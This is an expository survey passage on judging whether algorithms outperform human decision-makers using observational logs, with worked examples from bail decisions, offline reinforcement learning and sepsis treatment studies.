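Pooling judges can hide differences between them. Two judges may disagree because they weigh the harm of jail differently or because they notice different things. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tests, for each judge separately, whether any set of preferences and any private information could explain that judge's decisions.

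Without more assumptions, any judge's decisions could be explained by accurate predictions of risk. The judge might care about every recorded fact for its own sake, or every jailed defendant might have been certain to miss court. Rambachan therefore assumes that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, affect a judge's decision only by changing the predicted risk. Other facts, such as race, may also affect how willing the judge is to jail somebody. Because judges are assigned almost at random, it is then possible to limit how risky the jailed defendants could have been.

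In a made-up example, a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants of one race with clean records, and a tenth of those released miss court, which is 9% of the whole group. Even if the other 10% would all have missed court, the total would be at most 19%. A strict judge hears similar defendants and releases 70%, of whom a tenth also miss court, or 7% of the group. The 30% whom the strict judge jails can therefore account for at most 12 percentage points, so at most 40% of them would have missed court.

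Suppose the same strict judge releases some defendants of that race who have bad records, and half of them miss court. These defendants were riskier on average than the jailed defendants with clean records could have been. A judge who predicted risk correctly and applied a single risk threshold to that race would not have made both choices, whatever other information the judge had.

Rambachan found such mistakes among at least 20% of New York City's judges. The rest may also have made mistakes, because the test can't detect any that an unusual preference or private information could explain.

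The mistakes were mainly about people with very high or very low predicted risk. Judges didn't distinguish between these two groups as much as they should have. Rambachan's 2022 working paper simulates replacing the judges who made mistakes, and measures the result by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailings. Using an algorithm only for the very high-risk and very low-risk cases never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Using it for all their cases could be better or worse depending on the weights, with a worst-case result up to 25% worse than the judges'.

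This supports a narrower use of algorithms than the New York simulation does. The algorithm can correct judges where there is strong evidence of a mistake, while judges still decide the cases in the middle, where hidden information could easily justify their decision.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many courts already show judges a risk score and let them overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overruled the score. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Because the release rates match, a judge who overruled the score only to release more or fewer people would do as well as the algorithm, while one who predicted misconduct better would outperform it.

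The algorithm releases everybody below some cut-off on the score, including people whom judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated how those jailed people would have behaved by extrapolating from differences between judges, who are assigned to cases almost at random. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of the defendants below a cut-off, and 12%, 13% and 14% of those released miss court or get arrested again. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everybody below the cut-off gives 15%. If a judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm has a misconduct rate of 17%, the judge's overrides have raised misconduct by two percentage points.

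On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others and for people with similar records, but they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. A model trained to predict their decisions from the record did worse than they did, whereas in New York such a model did better than the judges. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and less to race and other demographic facts.

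The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this evidence, because no judge released everybody. A straight line through the three judges' results gives 15%, but the true figure would be higher if the people whom even the most lenient judge would detain were much riskier than the rest. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in other ways, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and used bounds for everybody else.

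### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoids both imputation and extrapolation by using the Dane County trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment calculates scores from the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and a fixed formula turns those scores into a recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

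The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it, compared with 69.9% when the judge didn't. But the judge's error rate didn't change. An error means releasing somebody without bail who then misbehaves, or demanding bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it.

We can measure this change exactly, even though we can't observe the second kind of error. Let M be 1 if a defendant would misbehave when released without bail, and 0 otherwise. Count a wrong release as a cost of 1 and an unnecessary demand for bail as a cost of ℓ. The average cost of a set of decisions is

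R = P(M = 1, released) + ℓ P(M = 0, bail)

Randomisation makes the two groups of defendants alike, so P(M = 0) is the same in both. If the judge releases more of the people who would behave well, unnecessary demands for bail must fall by the same amount. The effect of showing the recommendation is therefore

R(with) − R(without) = ΔP(M = 1, released) − ℓ ΔP(M = 0, released)

where Δ is the difference between the two groups. Both terms concern only people who were released, so their outcomes are in the log. This requires that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants about their scores and this changed how they behaved.

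The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so that option is harder to evaluate. The table compares the formula's recommendations with the judge's decisions in the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the recommendations.

| | Formula: release | Formula: bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the formula agree, their costs cancel. Let p be the share of cases in which only the formula would demand bail, and f the fraction of those people who misbehaved after the judge released them. Let q be the share in which only the judge demanded bail, and s the fraction of those people who would have misbehaved if released. Then

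R(formula) − R(judge) = p[ℓ(1 − f) − f] + q[s − ℓ(1 − s)]

Only s is missing from the log. The final term ranges from −ℓq, if nobody in the last group would have misbehaved, to q, if everybody would have. The width of this range is (1 + ℓ)q, the formula that D'Amour gives for a log with one decision-maker. In the table, q is 89/943, or 9.4%, so the range is 19 percentage points wide if both kinds of error are weighted equally.

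A range this wide can still settle the question. If fewer than 53 of the 195 people whom only the formula would have given bail misbehaved, the formula would make more errors than the judge, even if all 89 people in the opposite cell would have behaved.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both groups in the trial. Among people whom the formula would release, the share who would misbehave is at least as large as the share who did so in either group, and the same is true of the share who would behave well. We can therefore use the higher of the two groups' figures as the minimum for each share. D'Amour notes that this gives a narrower range than the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses only the more lenient group.

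The formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to set bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

### Why did the algorithm win in New York and lose in Dane County?

In the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges. In Dane County, the formula was harsher than the judge, recommending bail for 36% of defendants in the table, while the judge demanded it from 25%. A harsher rule can make more errors even if it is better at identifying who is risky.

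Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released. A judge who demands bail from 250 people at random makes 225 unnecessary demands and 75 wrong releases, a total of 300 errors. Using a score to select 360 people for bail, 72 of whom would commit a crime, results in 288 unnecessary demands and 28 wrong releases, a total of 316. The score looks worse than random selection. But if it were used to select only 250 people, and 20% of them would commit a crime as before, there would be 250 errors, fewer than the judge made. Even with 360 people selected, the score would do better than the judge if a wrong release counted as more than about 1.3 unnecessary demands.

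The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against letting that formula decide in its current form, at least when the two kinds of error count equally. It is weaker evidence that the judge ranked defendants by risk better than the formula did.

Comparing them at the same bail rate would require stronger assumptions. In that case p equals q, and the difference in cost becomes

R(algorithm) − R(judge) = (1 + ℓ) q (s − f)

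The algorithm is better than the judge if the people only it would release are less risky than the people the judge released but it would jail or give bail. The judge didn't release the first group, so their risk, s, could be anything from 0 to 1, and a log from one decision-maker can't show which is better without further assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues could make progress because New York had many judges, and the lenient ones had released some people whom strict ones would have jailed.

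The algorithms also differed. The one in New York learned from several hundred thousand local cases, while the Dane County formula applied fixed rules to ten facts. The formula's simplicity can't fully explain the different results, because even an ordinary logistic regression outperformed the judges in New York. The more complex algorithm's gains there were about 25% larger. New York's judges also already had some statistical help from a six-item checklist that produced a recommendation.

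The outcomes also differed somewhat. New York's main results concern missed court dates, while the Dane County trial also looked at new crimes and new violent crimes. When an outcome is rare, most of the bail demands made under a harsh rule are unnecessary, which counts heavily against the rule. Cash bail also doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay and go home.

Finally, the Dane County trial tested only one judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, one judge in ten outperformed the algorithm, so one judge can do well even if most do badly. The most direct way to find out which kind of judge a court has would be to randomly release some of the defendants whom the judge would jail but the algorithm would release, and count how many return to court.

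## What changes when each decision affects the next?

A judge usually makes one bail decision per defendant, but a doctor in intensive care may adjust the same patient's treatment every hour. A drug given in the morning changes the patient's blood pressure at noon, which affects the next dose. To evaluate a new policy from a log of such decisions, an analyst has to work out what condition patients would have been in at each decision under that policy, as well as how they would have responded to the treatment it chose. But an algorithm can also outperform the doctors in a new way, by combining good decisions from different doctors into a course of treatment that none of them gave.

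Reinforcement learning describes such a sequence in terms of states and transitions. The state Xₜ is what the log records about the patient at step t, Aₜ is the doctor's action, and Yₜ is the reward, meaning the outcome at that step. In many medical logs the reward is zero until the last step, when the patient has survived or died. A transition is the move to the next state, and its probabilities depend on the current state and action. The horizon, T, is the number of steps, and a trajectory is one patient's whole sequence. A policy's value is now the average total reward if it made every decision:

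V(π) = E_π[Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_T]

Many methods multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The examples here omit this factor.

Suppose the clinic sees each of its 1,000 patients on two days, and all of them arrive in the same condition. Treatment on day 1 makes 80% of patients stable by day 2, compared with 40% without treatment. A rota assigns 500 patients to each doctor. Dr A treats all of them on both days, and Dr B treats none on either day.

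| Day 1 | Condition on day 2 | Day 2 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (Dr A) | Stable | Treated | 280 of 400 (0.70) |
| Treated (Dr A) | Unstable | Treated | 50 of 100 (0.50) |
| Untreated (Dr B) | Stable | Untreated | 180 of 200 (0.90) |
| Untreated (Dr B) | Unstable | Untreated | 90 of 300 (0.30) |

Dr A's patients recover at a rate of 0.66 and Dr B's at 0.54, which gives 0.60 overall. The table suggests that a better policy is to treat everybody on day 1 and only the unstable patients on day 2, which neither doctor has ever done.

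The condition on day 2 is hard to adjust for because it results from the first decision and, in most real logs, also influences the second. Comparing only patients in the same condition on day 2 misses the benefit of early treatment, which is that more patients become stable, but ignoring the condition brings back the confounding in the second decision. The methods below avoid both mistakes by handling one decision at a time.

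### Trajectory weights multiply

When a patient's treatment involves several decisions, their importance weights multiply. If Hₛ is everything in the log up to the decision at step s, then the weight after t steps is

w₁:ₜ = [π(A₁|H₁) / h(A₁|H₁)] × … × [π(Aₜ|Hₜ) / h(Aₜ|Hₜ)]

Suppose the new policy always picks a single action at each step, and the human picks the same action half the time. Each matching step doubles the weight, so a trajectory that matches at all ten steps has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A single mismatch makes the weight zero. About one trajectory in 1,024 matches at every step, so a log of 1,000 patients has a 38% chance of containing no such trajectory. If it contains exactly one, a self-normalised estimate of the recovery rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that patient recovered.

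| How often the human takes the policy's action | Trajectories that match for 10 steps | Trajectories that match for 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10³⁶ |
| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 310,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 30% |

Weighting whole trajectories is therefore practical only for short sequences, or for policies that rarely differ from the human's. Guarantees for learning have the same problem. Kim and colleagues' regret bound contains the sum of η⁻ᵗ over all steps, where η is the smallest propensity. If η is 0.5, the sum is 2 for one decision and 2,046 for ten.

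The weights also require the earlier assumptions to hold at every step. Given everything recorded so far, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to the patient's later potential outcomes and states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this sequential exchangeability and notes that describing a problem in reinforcement learning terms does not make the assumption true.

Overlap must also hold at every step, and in the two-day clinic it doesn't, because nobody who got treatment on day 1 went without it on day 2. The only trajectories that match the better policy are those of Dr A's 100 unstable patients, who each have a weight of 2. The estimate is 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.10. The average weight is only 0.2, whereas it would be close to 1 if overlap held.

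Per-decision weighting reduces the problem when rewards arrive along the way. A decision on day 2 can't change a reward on day 1, so each reward needs only the ratios up to its own step:

V(π) = E[w₁:₁Y₁ + w₁:₂Y₂ + … + w₁:_T Y_T]

The ratios for later steps average 1 whatever has happened so far, so leaving them out of a reward's weight changes the estimate's noise but not its average. In the ten-step example, the first reward has a weight of at most 2 instead of 1,024. If the only reward is survival at the end, per-decision weighting doesn't help.

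### Working backwards from the last decision

Fitted Q evaluation, the sequential version of the direct method, needs no weights. Let Qₜ(x,a) be the expected total reward from step t onwards for a patient in state x who gets action a, if π makes all the later decisions. The analyst estimates it backwards:

1. Fit a model Q̂_T that predicts the last reward from the last state and action.
2. Average its predictions over the actions π would take, which gives each state a predicted value, V̂_T(x).
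3. Go back one step and fit Q̂ to the reward at that step plus the predicted value of the next state.
4. Repeat until step 1, then average V̂₁ over the patients' first states.

In the two-day clinic, the better policy's predicted value on day 2 is 0.90 for stable patients, based on Dr B's records, and 0.50 for unstable patients, based on Dr A's. Of the 500 patients treated on day 1, 400 became stable and 100 did not. The policy's value is therefore (400 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.50)/500 = 0.82.

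This calculation assumes that Dr B's stable patients show how Dr A's would have done without further treatment. In general, the current state must contain everything from the past that affects the future. This requirement is called the Markov property. The model must also predict accurately, because an error at the last step becomes part of the target at every earlier step.

Marginalised weights also use the Markov property. Each weight is how often a combination of state and action would occur under the better policy, divided by how often it occurs in the log, regardless of how the patient got there. In the log, 20% of patients were stable and untreated on day 2. Under the better policy 80% would be, so these patients have a weight of 4. Unstable, treated patients made up 10% of the log and would make up 20% under the better policy, so their weight is 2. The estimate is (4 × 180 + 2 × 50)/1,000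 = 0.82. The drawback is that the weights depend on an estimate of how often an untried policy would lead to each state.

The sequential doubly robust estimator corrects the backward predictions with trajectory weights:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ V̂₁ + Σₜ w₁:ₜ (Yₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂ₜ) ]

All the terms in square brackets refer to patient i, and V̂ after the last step is zero. If the predictions are right, Yₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ equals Q̂ₜ on average, so the corrections average zero. If the weights are right instead, w₁:ₜQ̂ₜ and w₁:ₜ₋₁V̂ₜ have the same average, so each prediction cancels with one from the step before and only the weighted rewards remain.

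As with a single decision, the bias consists of propensity errors multiplied by prediction errors. Kim and colleagues' formula multiplies each of these products by the weights from earlier steps, then adds them up over all the steps. The variance still contains the squared trajectory weights, so the estimate remains unreliable when almost no trajectory in the log matches.

| Method | Estimate for the better policy | Main requirement beyond sequential unconfoundedness |
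|---|---|---|
| Trajectory or per-decision weights | 0.10 | The log contains every sequence the policy could produce |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.82 | The Markov property and accurate predictions |
| Marginalised weights | 0.82 | The Markov property and accurate frequencies |
| Doubly robust | 0.82 | Accurate predictions, or accurate weights with overlap |

Because overlap fails here, the doubly robust estimate is right only because the predictions are.

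*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found no consistent winner. Self-normalised per-decision weights tended to do best among the weighting methods. Fitted Q evaluation was the best of the direct methods when data were scarce. A method based on marginalised weights did well with long horizons and very different policies when there were few possible states, but could do worse than other direct methods when the state was an image. Voloshin and colleagues also note that analysts can't tune these methods in the usual way, because a log contains no true value to check an estimate against.

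### Joining parts of different trajectories

A learner can find a good policy, rather than evaluate a given one, by working backwards in the same way but choosing the action with the highest prediction at each step. This is the idea behind Q-learning. In the two-day clinic, stable patients do better on day 2 without treatment (0.90 against 0.70) and unstable patients do better with it (0.50 against 0.30). On day 1, treatment has a value of 0.82 and waiting has a value of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66. The learner therefore finds the better policy, which is to treat patients on day 1 and then treat only the unstable ones on day 2.

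Under this policy, most patients would be treated, become stable, and then be left alone, a path that no patient in the log followed. The first half of the path comes from Dr A's records and the second from Dr B's. Researchers call this stitching, and it works because both doctors had stable patients on day 2.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Imitate Dr B | 0.54 |
| Imitate both doctors in proportion | 0.60 |
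| Take the most common action among patients who recovered | 0.62 |
| Imitate Dr A | 0.66 |
| Join Dr A's first decision to the better second decision | 0.82 |

Copying only the successful cases does badly. Among stable patients who recovered, 280 were treated on day 2 and 180 were not, so an algorithm that copies these cases treats stable patients. But treatment is more common among these recovered patients only because Dr A had more stable patients.

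Stitching can fail if the state leaves something out. Dr B's stable patients improved without help, so they may have been tougher than Dr A's. Suppose Dr A's stable patients would have recovered at a rate of only 0.60 if treatment had stopped. The log would look the same, but the combined policy's value would be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58, worse than Dr A's 0.66.

The analyst could protect against this by adding the day 1 treatment to the day 2 state. But estimating the effect of stopping treatment would then require patients who stopped after starting it, and the log contains none. A coarse description of the patient makes stitching easy but possibly wrong, and adding detail to correct this can make stitching impossible.

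### How untried actions inflate the estimates

The doctors at the two-day clinic gave at most one dose on day 2. Suppose the learner may give up to four, and its model assumes that each dose changes the recovery rate by the same amount. For unstable patients, one dose raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.50, so the model predicts a rate of 1.10 with four doses, and the learner chooses four.

The error then spreads to day 1. Unstable patients now have a predicted value of 1.10, higher than the 0.90 for stable ones. Waiting on day 1 has a predicted value of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.02, compared with 0.94 for treatment, because more patients become unstable without treatment. The learner therefore withholds treatment on day 1. If four doses actually lead to a recovery rate of 0.20, this policy has a value of 0.48, lower than either doctor's.

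The winner's curse can have the same effect without any extrapolation. Suppose each step has 25 equally good actions, and the estimate of each action's value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.10 too high. The learner uses this inflated number as its target for the previous step, where choosing the maximum adds another 0.10. After ten steps the total error is about 1, as large as the difference between certain death and certain recovery. The learner would soon discover the mistake if it could try its chosen actions on new patients, which it cannot do with only a log.

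### Pessimism over a sequence

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each prediction before choosing an action, and carries the reduced value back to the previous step. Let bₜ(x,a) be the penalty, and suppose it is at least as large as the error that estimation adds at that step. Then

regret ≤ 2 × the total penalty along the best policy's own path, on average

As with a single decision, the bound doesn't depend on the penalties for all other actions. If the data has no examples of a four-dose treatment, that treatment gets a huge penalty and the learner avoids it, but the penalty doesn't weaken the guarantee.

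The usual measure of coverage is C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would reach a state and take an action there, d*(x,a), and how often that combination occurs in the log, d_h(x,a). If each penalty is c/√(n d_h(x,a)), where c is a constant, and the best policy takes one definite action in each state, then the average penalty at one step is

Σₓ d*(x,a) × c/√(n d_h(x,a)) ≤ c √(C*/n) Σₓ √d*(x,a) ≤ c √(S C*/n)

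where a is the best policy's action in state x and S is the number of states. The first inequality uses the definition of C*. The second holds because the frequencies d* add up to 1, and the square roots of S numbers that add up to 1 can total at most √S. Regret over T steps is therefore at most 2cT√(SC*/n).

In the two-day clinic, C* is 4, the weight on stable, untreated patients. In the ten-step example, it would be 2 if the doctors' choices didn't affect the next state, but it could reach 1,024 if every departure from the policy led to different states from then on. So if the Markov property holds, data with good coverage of states doesn't need to contain matching trajectories.

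Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee of this type in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, with regret that shrinks in proportion to √(SC*/n), up to logarithmic and horizon factors. Steier (2025) surveys later results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and warns that if C* is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions, however simple the problem is otherwise. Steier advises estimating coverage first and not deploying a learned policy where coverage is poor.

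### When does this beat imitation?

C* also helps to compare offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed log and its rewards) with imitation. If the human already follows the best policy, C* is 1 and imitation is hard to beat, because its regret can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If C* is larger but finite, the human sometimes does the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and rewards help the learner tell which is which. For single decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that one pessimistic algorithm can adapt to both situations without knowing C* in advance.

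*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that offline reinforcement learning can do better than imitation, even with expert data, when only a few decisions are critical. When the sequence of decisions is long, offline reinforcement learning on worse but sufficiently noisy data can even beat imitating an expert. Experiments with simulated robots, mazes and Atari games support these results, particularly when rewards are rare or the data are noisy.

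Suppose a treatment takes 100 decisions, only two of them matter, and doctors get each one wrong 5% of the time, at random. About 90% of patients do well, and comparing them with the rest shows which two decisions matter and which action is right for each. An algorithm that copies the doctors exactly, errors included, also succeeds 90% of the time. Now suppose all 100 decisions matter and a single error is fatal. Only 0.6% of patients survive, so the records of 1,000 patients contain about six successes, which are too few to learn much from. But an algorithm that always took the doctors' most common action would still be right every time, because the errors are random.

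The comparison changes if the humans saw something the log omits. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates this with the video game Pong. An expert program tends to hit the ball to the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner. The researchers hid the opponent from the learner, which made centre shots look better than they were. Two standard learners trained on this log never learned to play well, although the expert that produced it played optimally.

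Their alternative maximises a worst-case value. When the expert took a different action from the one under evaluation, the method assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. It did better than standard methods in 12 modified Atari games. But the worst-case value can be very conservative. In the two-day clinic, the method guarantees only 0.32, about half of what the doctors achieve. It also assumes that hidden facts are drawn anew at each step, which doesn't hold for lasting conditions such as frailty.

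### The AI Clinician

Intensive care seems a good place to use these methods, because hospitals record patients' conditions and treatments there in detail. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses.

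The researchers developed the policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 others. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions, and the reward depended on whether the patient survived. The learned policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients who received the doses it recommended.

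Critics soon questioned both results. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and disputed that they were optimal. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) urged readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had all the information the doctors used, and how many patients the estimate was actually based on.

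The number of trajectories that match the recommendations at every step can be very small. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour steps. If doctors chose the recommended combination of doses 70% of the time, a high estimate given 25 options, about one in 600 full-length trajectories would match at all 18.

The 750 states are also coarse, so patients who differ in ways that matter to a doctor can share a state. The learner may then join the first half of one patient's treatment to the second half of a very different patient's. Sorting patients into states also discards details, which become hidden confounders even though the hospital recorded them.

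The mortality comparison can mislead in the same way as the clinic's raw recovery rates. If doctors give high doses mostly to the sickest patients, the death rate will be lower among patients whose care matched a low-dose policy, even if the drug does nothing. Adjusting for recorded severity removes only part of this bias.

Researchers still report comparisons of this kind, usually with some adjustment. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses VentPilot, a system for ventilator settings developed using data from 3,002 patients. In a weighted comparison of 283 patients, those whose care was closer to the system's recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator. In an outside group of 1,011, the difference was 3.1 days. The system also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q evaluation. No patient had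 been assigned to treatment guided by VentPilot.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician study did. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the learned rule determines only whether to start vasopressin.

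The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table describes the patients from those 227 hospitals.

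| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from the onset of shock to the start | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Using self-normalised trajectory weights, the researchers estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points of reward than the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52). Because points of reward don't translate directly into lives saved, they also compared deaths. After they adjusted for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the rule's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

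This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician because the action is simple, the outside data come from many hospitals, and the adjustment accounts for conditions that change from hour to hour. But the rule still differs greatly from what the doctors did. Under the rule, 8,884 of the 10,217 outside patients would have been started on vasopressin, while the doctors started it in 3,186. Even if we ignore timing, at most 44% of patients could have had care that matched the rule.

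Hidden confounding is also possible. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. Doctors might withhold vasopressin, as a second drug, from patients they no longer expect to save, which would make it look better than it is. If they instead kept it for patients who were getting worse in ways the record missed, it would look worse than it is.

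Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for this problem. One check applied the same analysis to whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which treatment should not affect. They also calculated E-values, which measure how strongly a hidden fact would have to be related to both treatment and death to explain a result away. If we treat the odds ratio of 0.81 as a ratio of risks, the standard formula gives an E-value of about 1.8. A hidden fact that made both matching care and survival 1.8 times as likely could account for the whole difference, and such a fact is plausible in intensive care.

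Clinicians had other reasons for caution. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to interpreting such studies, notes that the apparent benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, though the guide adds that some weaker evidence suggests timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

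### What randomised trials found

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The trial is probably VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic). According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended it only at 0.4.

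These thresholds lie on either side of the median doses at which the learned rule (0.20) and the doctors (0.37) started vasopressin. The trial therefore tested the rule's main recommendation, to start earlier and in more patients, but not the rule itself, which also uses other facts about each patient.

A rule that chooses the right patients could save lives even if earlier treatment does nothing on average, but a rule that treats 87% of patients isn't very selective. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 means about five fewer deaths per hundred. If earlier vasopressin had this effect on the 87% but no average effect across all patients, it would have to cause about 33 extra deaths per hundred among the remaining 13%. Confounding more likely explains much of the apparent benefit, unless the trial was too imprecise to detect a real effect. Doctors in VASSPR could also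 depart from the assigned strategy, which would reduce any difference between the strategies.

*Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to enrol 300 patients. The trial mainly tests whether prompts in the electronic record can get doctors to start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A direct test of the learned rule would use similar prompts to show the rule's hourly recommendation to doctors for a randomly chosen group of patients but not for the rest, and then compare death rates between the two groups. No such trial appears to have reported results by early December 2026.

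## When is a gain on the recorded outcome not a real gain?

The vasopressin rule beat the doctors by 31 points on a reward that its designers built from survival, blood pressure and other measurements. Any comparison between a learner and a human depends on how the outcome is defined. If the doctors were also pursuing something the log leaves out, a learner can beat them on the recorded outcome and still leave patients worse off.

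### What the human wanted and the log left out

Let Y be the recorded outcome and let Z be everything else the human cared about, measured in the same units. (Z has nothing to do with instruments here.) Write V_Y(π) and V_Z(π) for their averages under policy π. Suppose the human has all the learner's information and makes the best possible choices for Y + Z. No policy open to the learner can then have a higher total:

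V_Y(π) + V_Z(π) ≤ V_Y(h) + V_Z(h)

Rearranging gives

V_Y(π) − V_Y(h) ≤ V_Z(h) − V_Z(π)

The left side is the recorded gain in Y, and the right side is the unrecorded loss in Z. Compared with such a human, any algorithm that gains on Y loses at least as much on Z.

The clinic's 400 severe patients have a recovery rate of 0.60 with treatment and 0.30 without. Suppose treatment also causes kidney damage, which the log doesn't record. The doctors consider this damage as bad as a 0.10 drop in the chance of recovery for patients with strong kidneys and a 0.50 drop for patients with weak ones. Half the patients have weak kidneys, and the doctors treat only those with strong kidneys.

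| Policy for severe patients | Recovery (Y) | Kidney damage (Z) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The doctors' own policy | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Treat everybody | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

A learner trained with recovery as the only outcome treats everyone. Compared with the doctors, it gains 0.15 on Y but loses 0.25 on Z, a net loss of 0.10.

Methods for hidden confounding don't help here, because kidney strength affects the doctors' choices but not recovery, so unconfoundedness holds for Y. Even a randomised trial would confirm the learner's gain if it recorded only recoveries. The analyst has to measure the kidney damage, or at least work out how bad it would need to be to outweigh the gain. Treating everybody adds 200 patients, who gain 0.30 on average, so the new policy is worse if the average unrecorded harm to them exceeds 0.30. The doctors could say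 whether harm that large is plausible.

### Checking for omitted payoffs in bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. New York's judges may have been trying to prevent violence as well as missed court dates, so the researchers checked how other crimes would change if the algorithm released as many people as the judges did. Rearrests would fall by 11.1%, rearrests for violent crimes by 15%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes would reduce rearrests for them by 57.3% and still do better than the judges on missed court dates.

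The judges may also have cared about racial equality. Minority defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would jail. Another version of the algorithm ranked each racial group separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. This version kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates.

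A policy that does better on one aim and no worse on the others is better no matter how the aims are weighted. But this argument covers only measured aims, and the New York data had no information about jobs or families. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant because jail would leave children without a parent.

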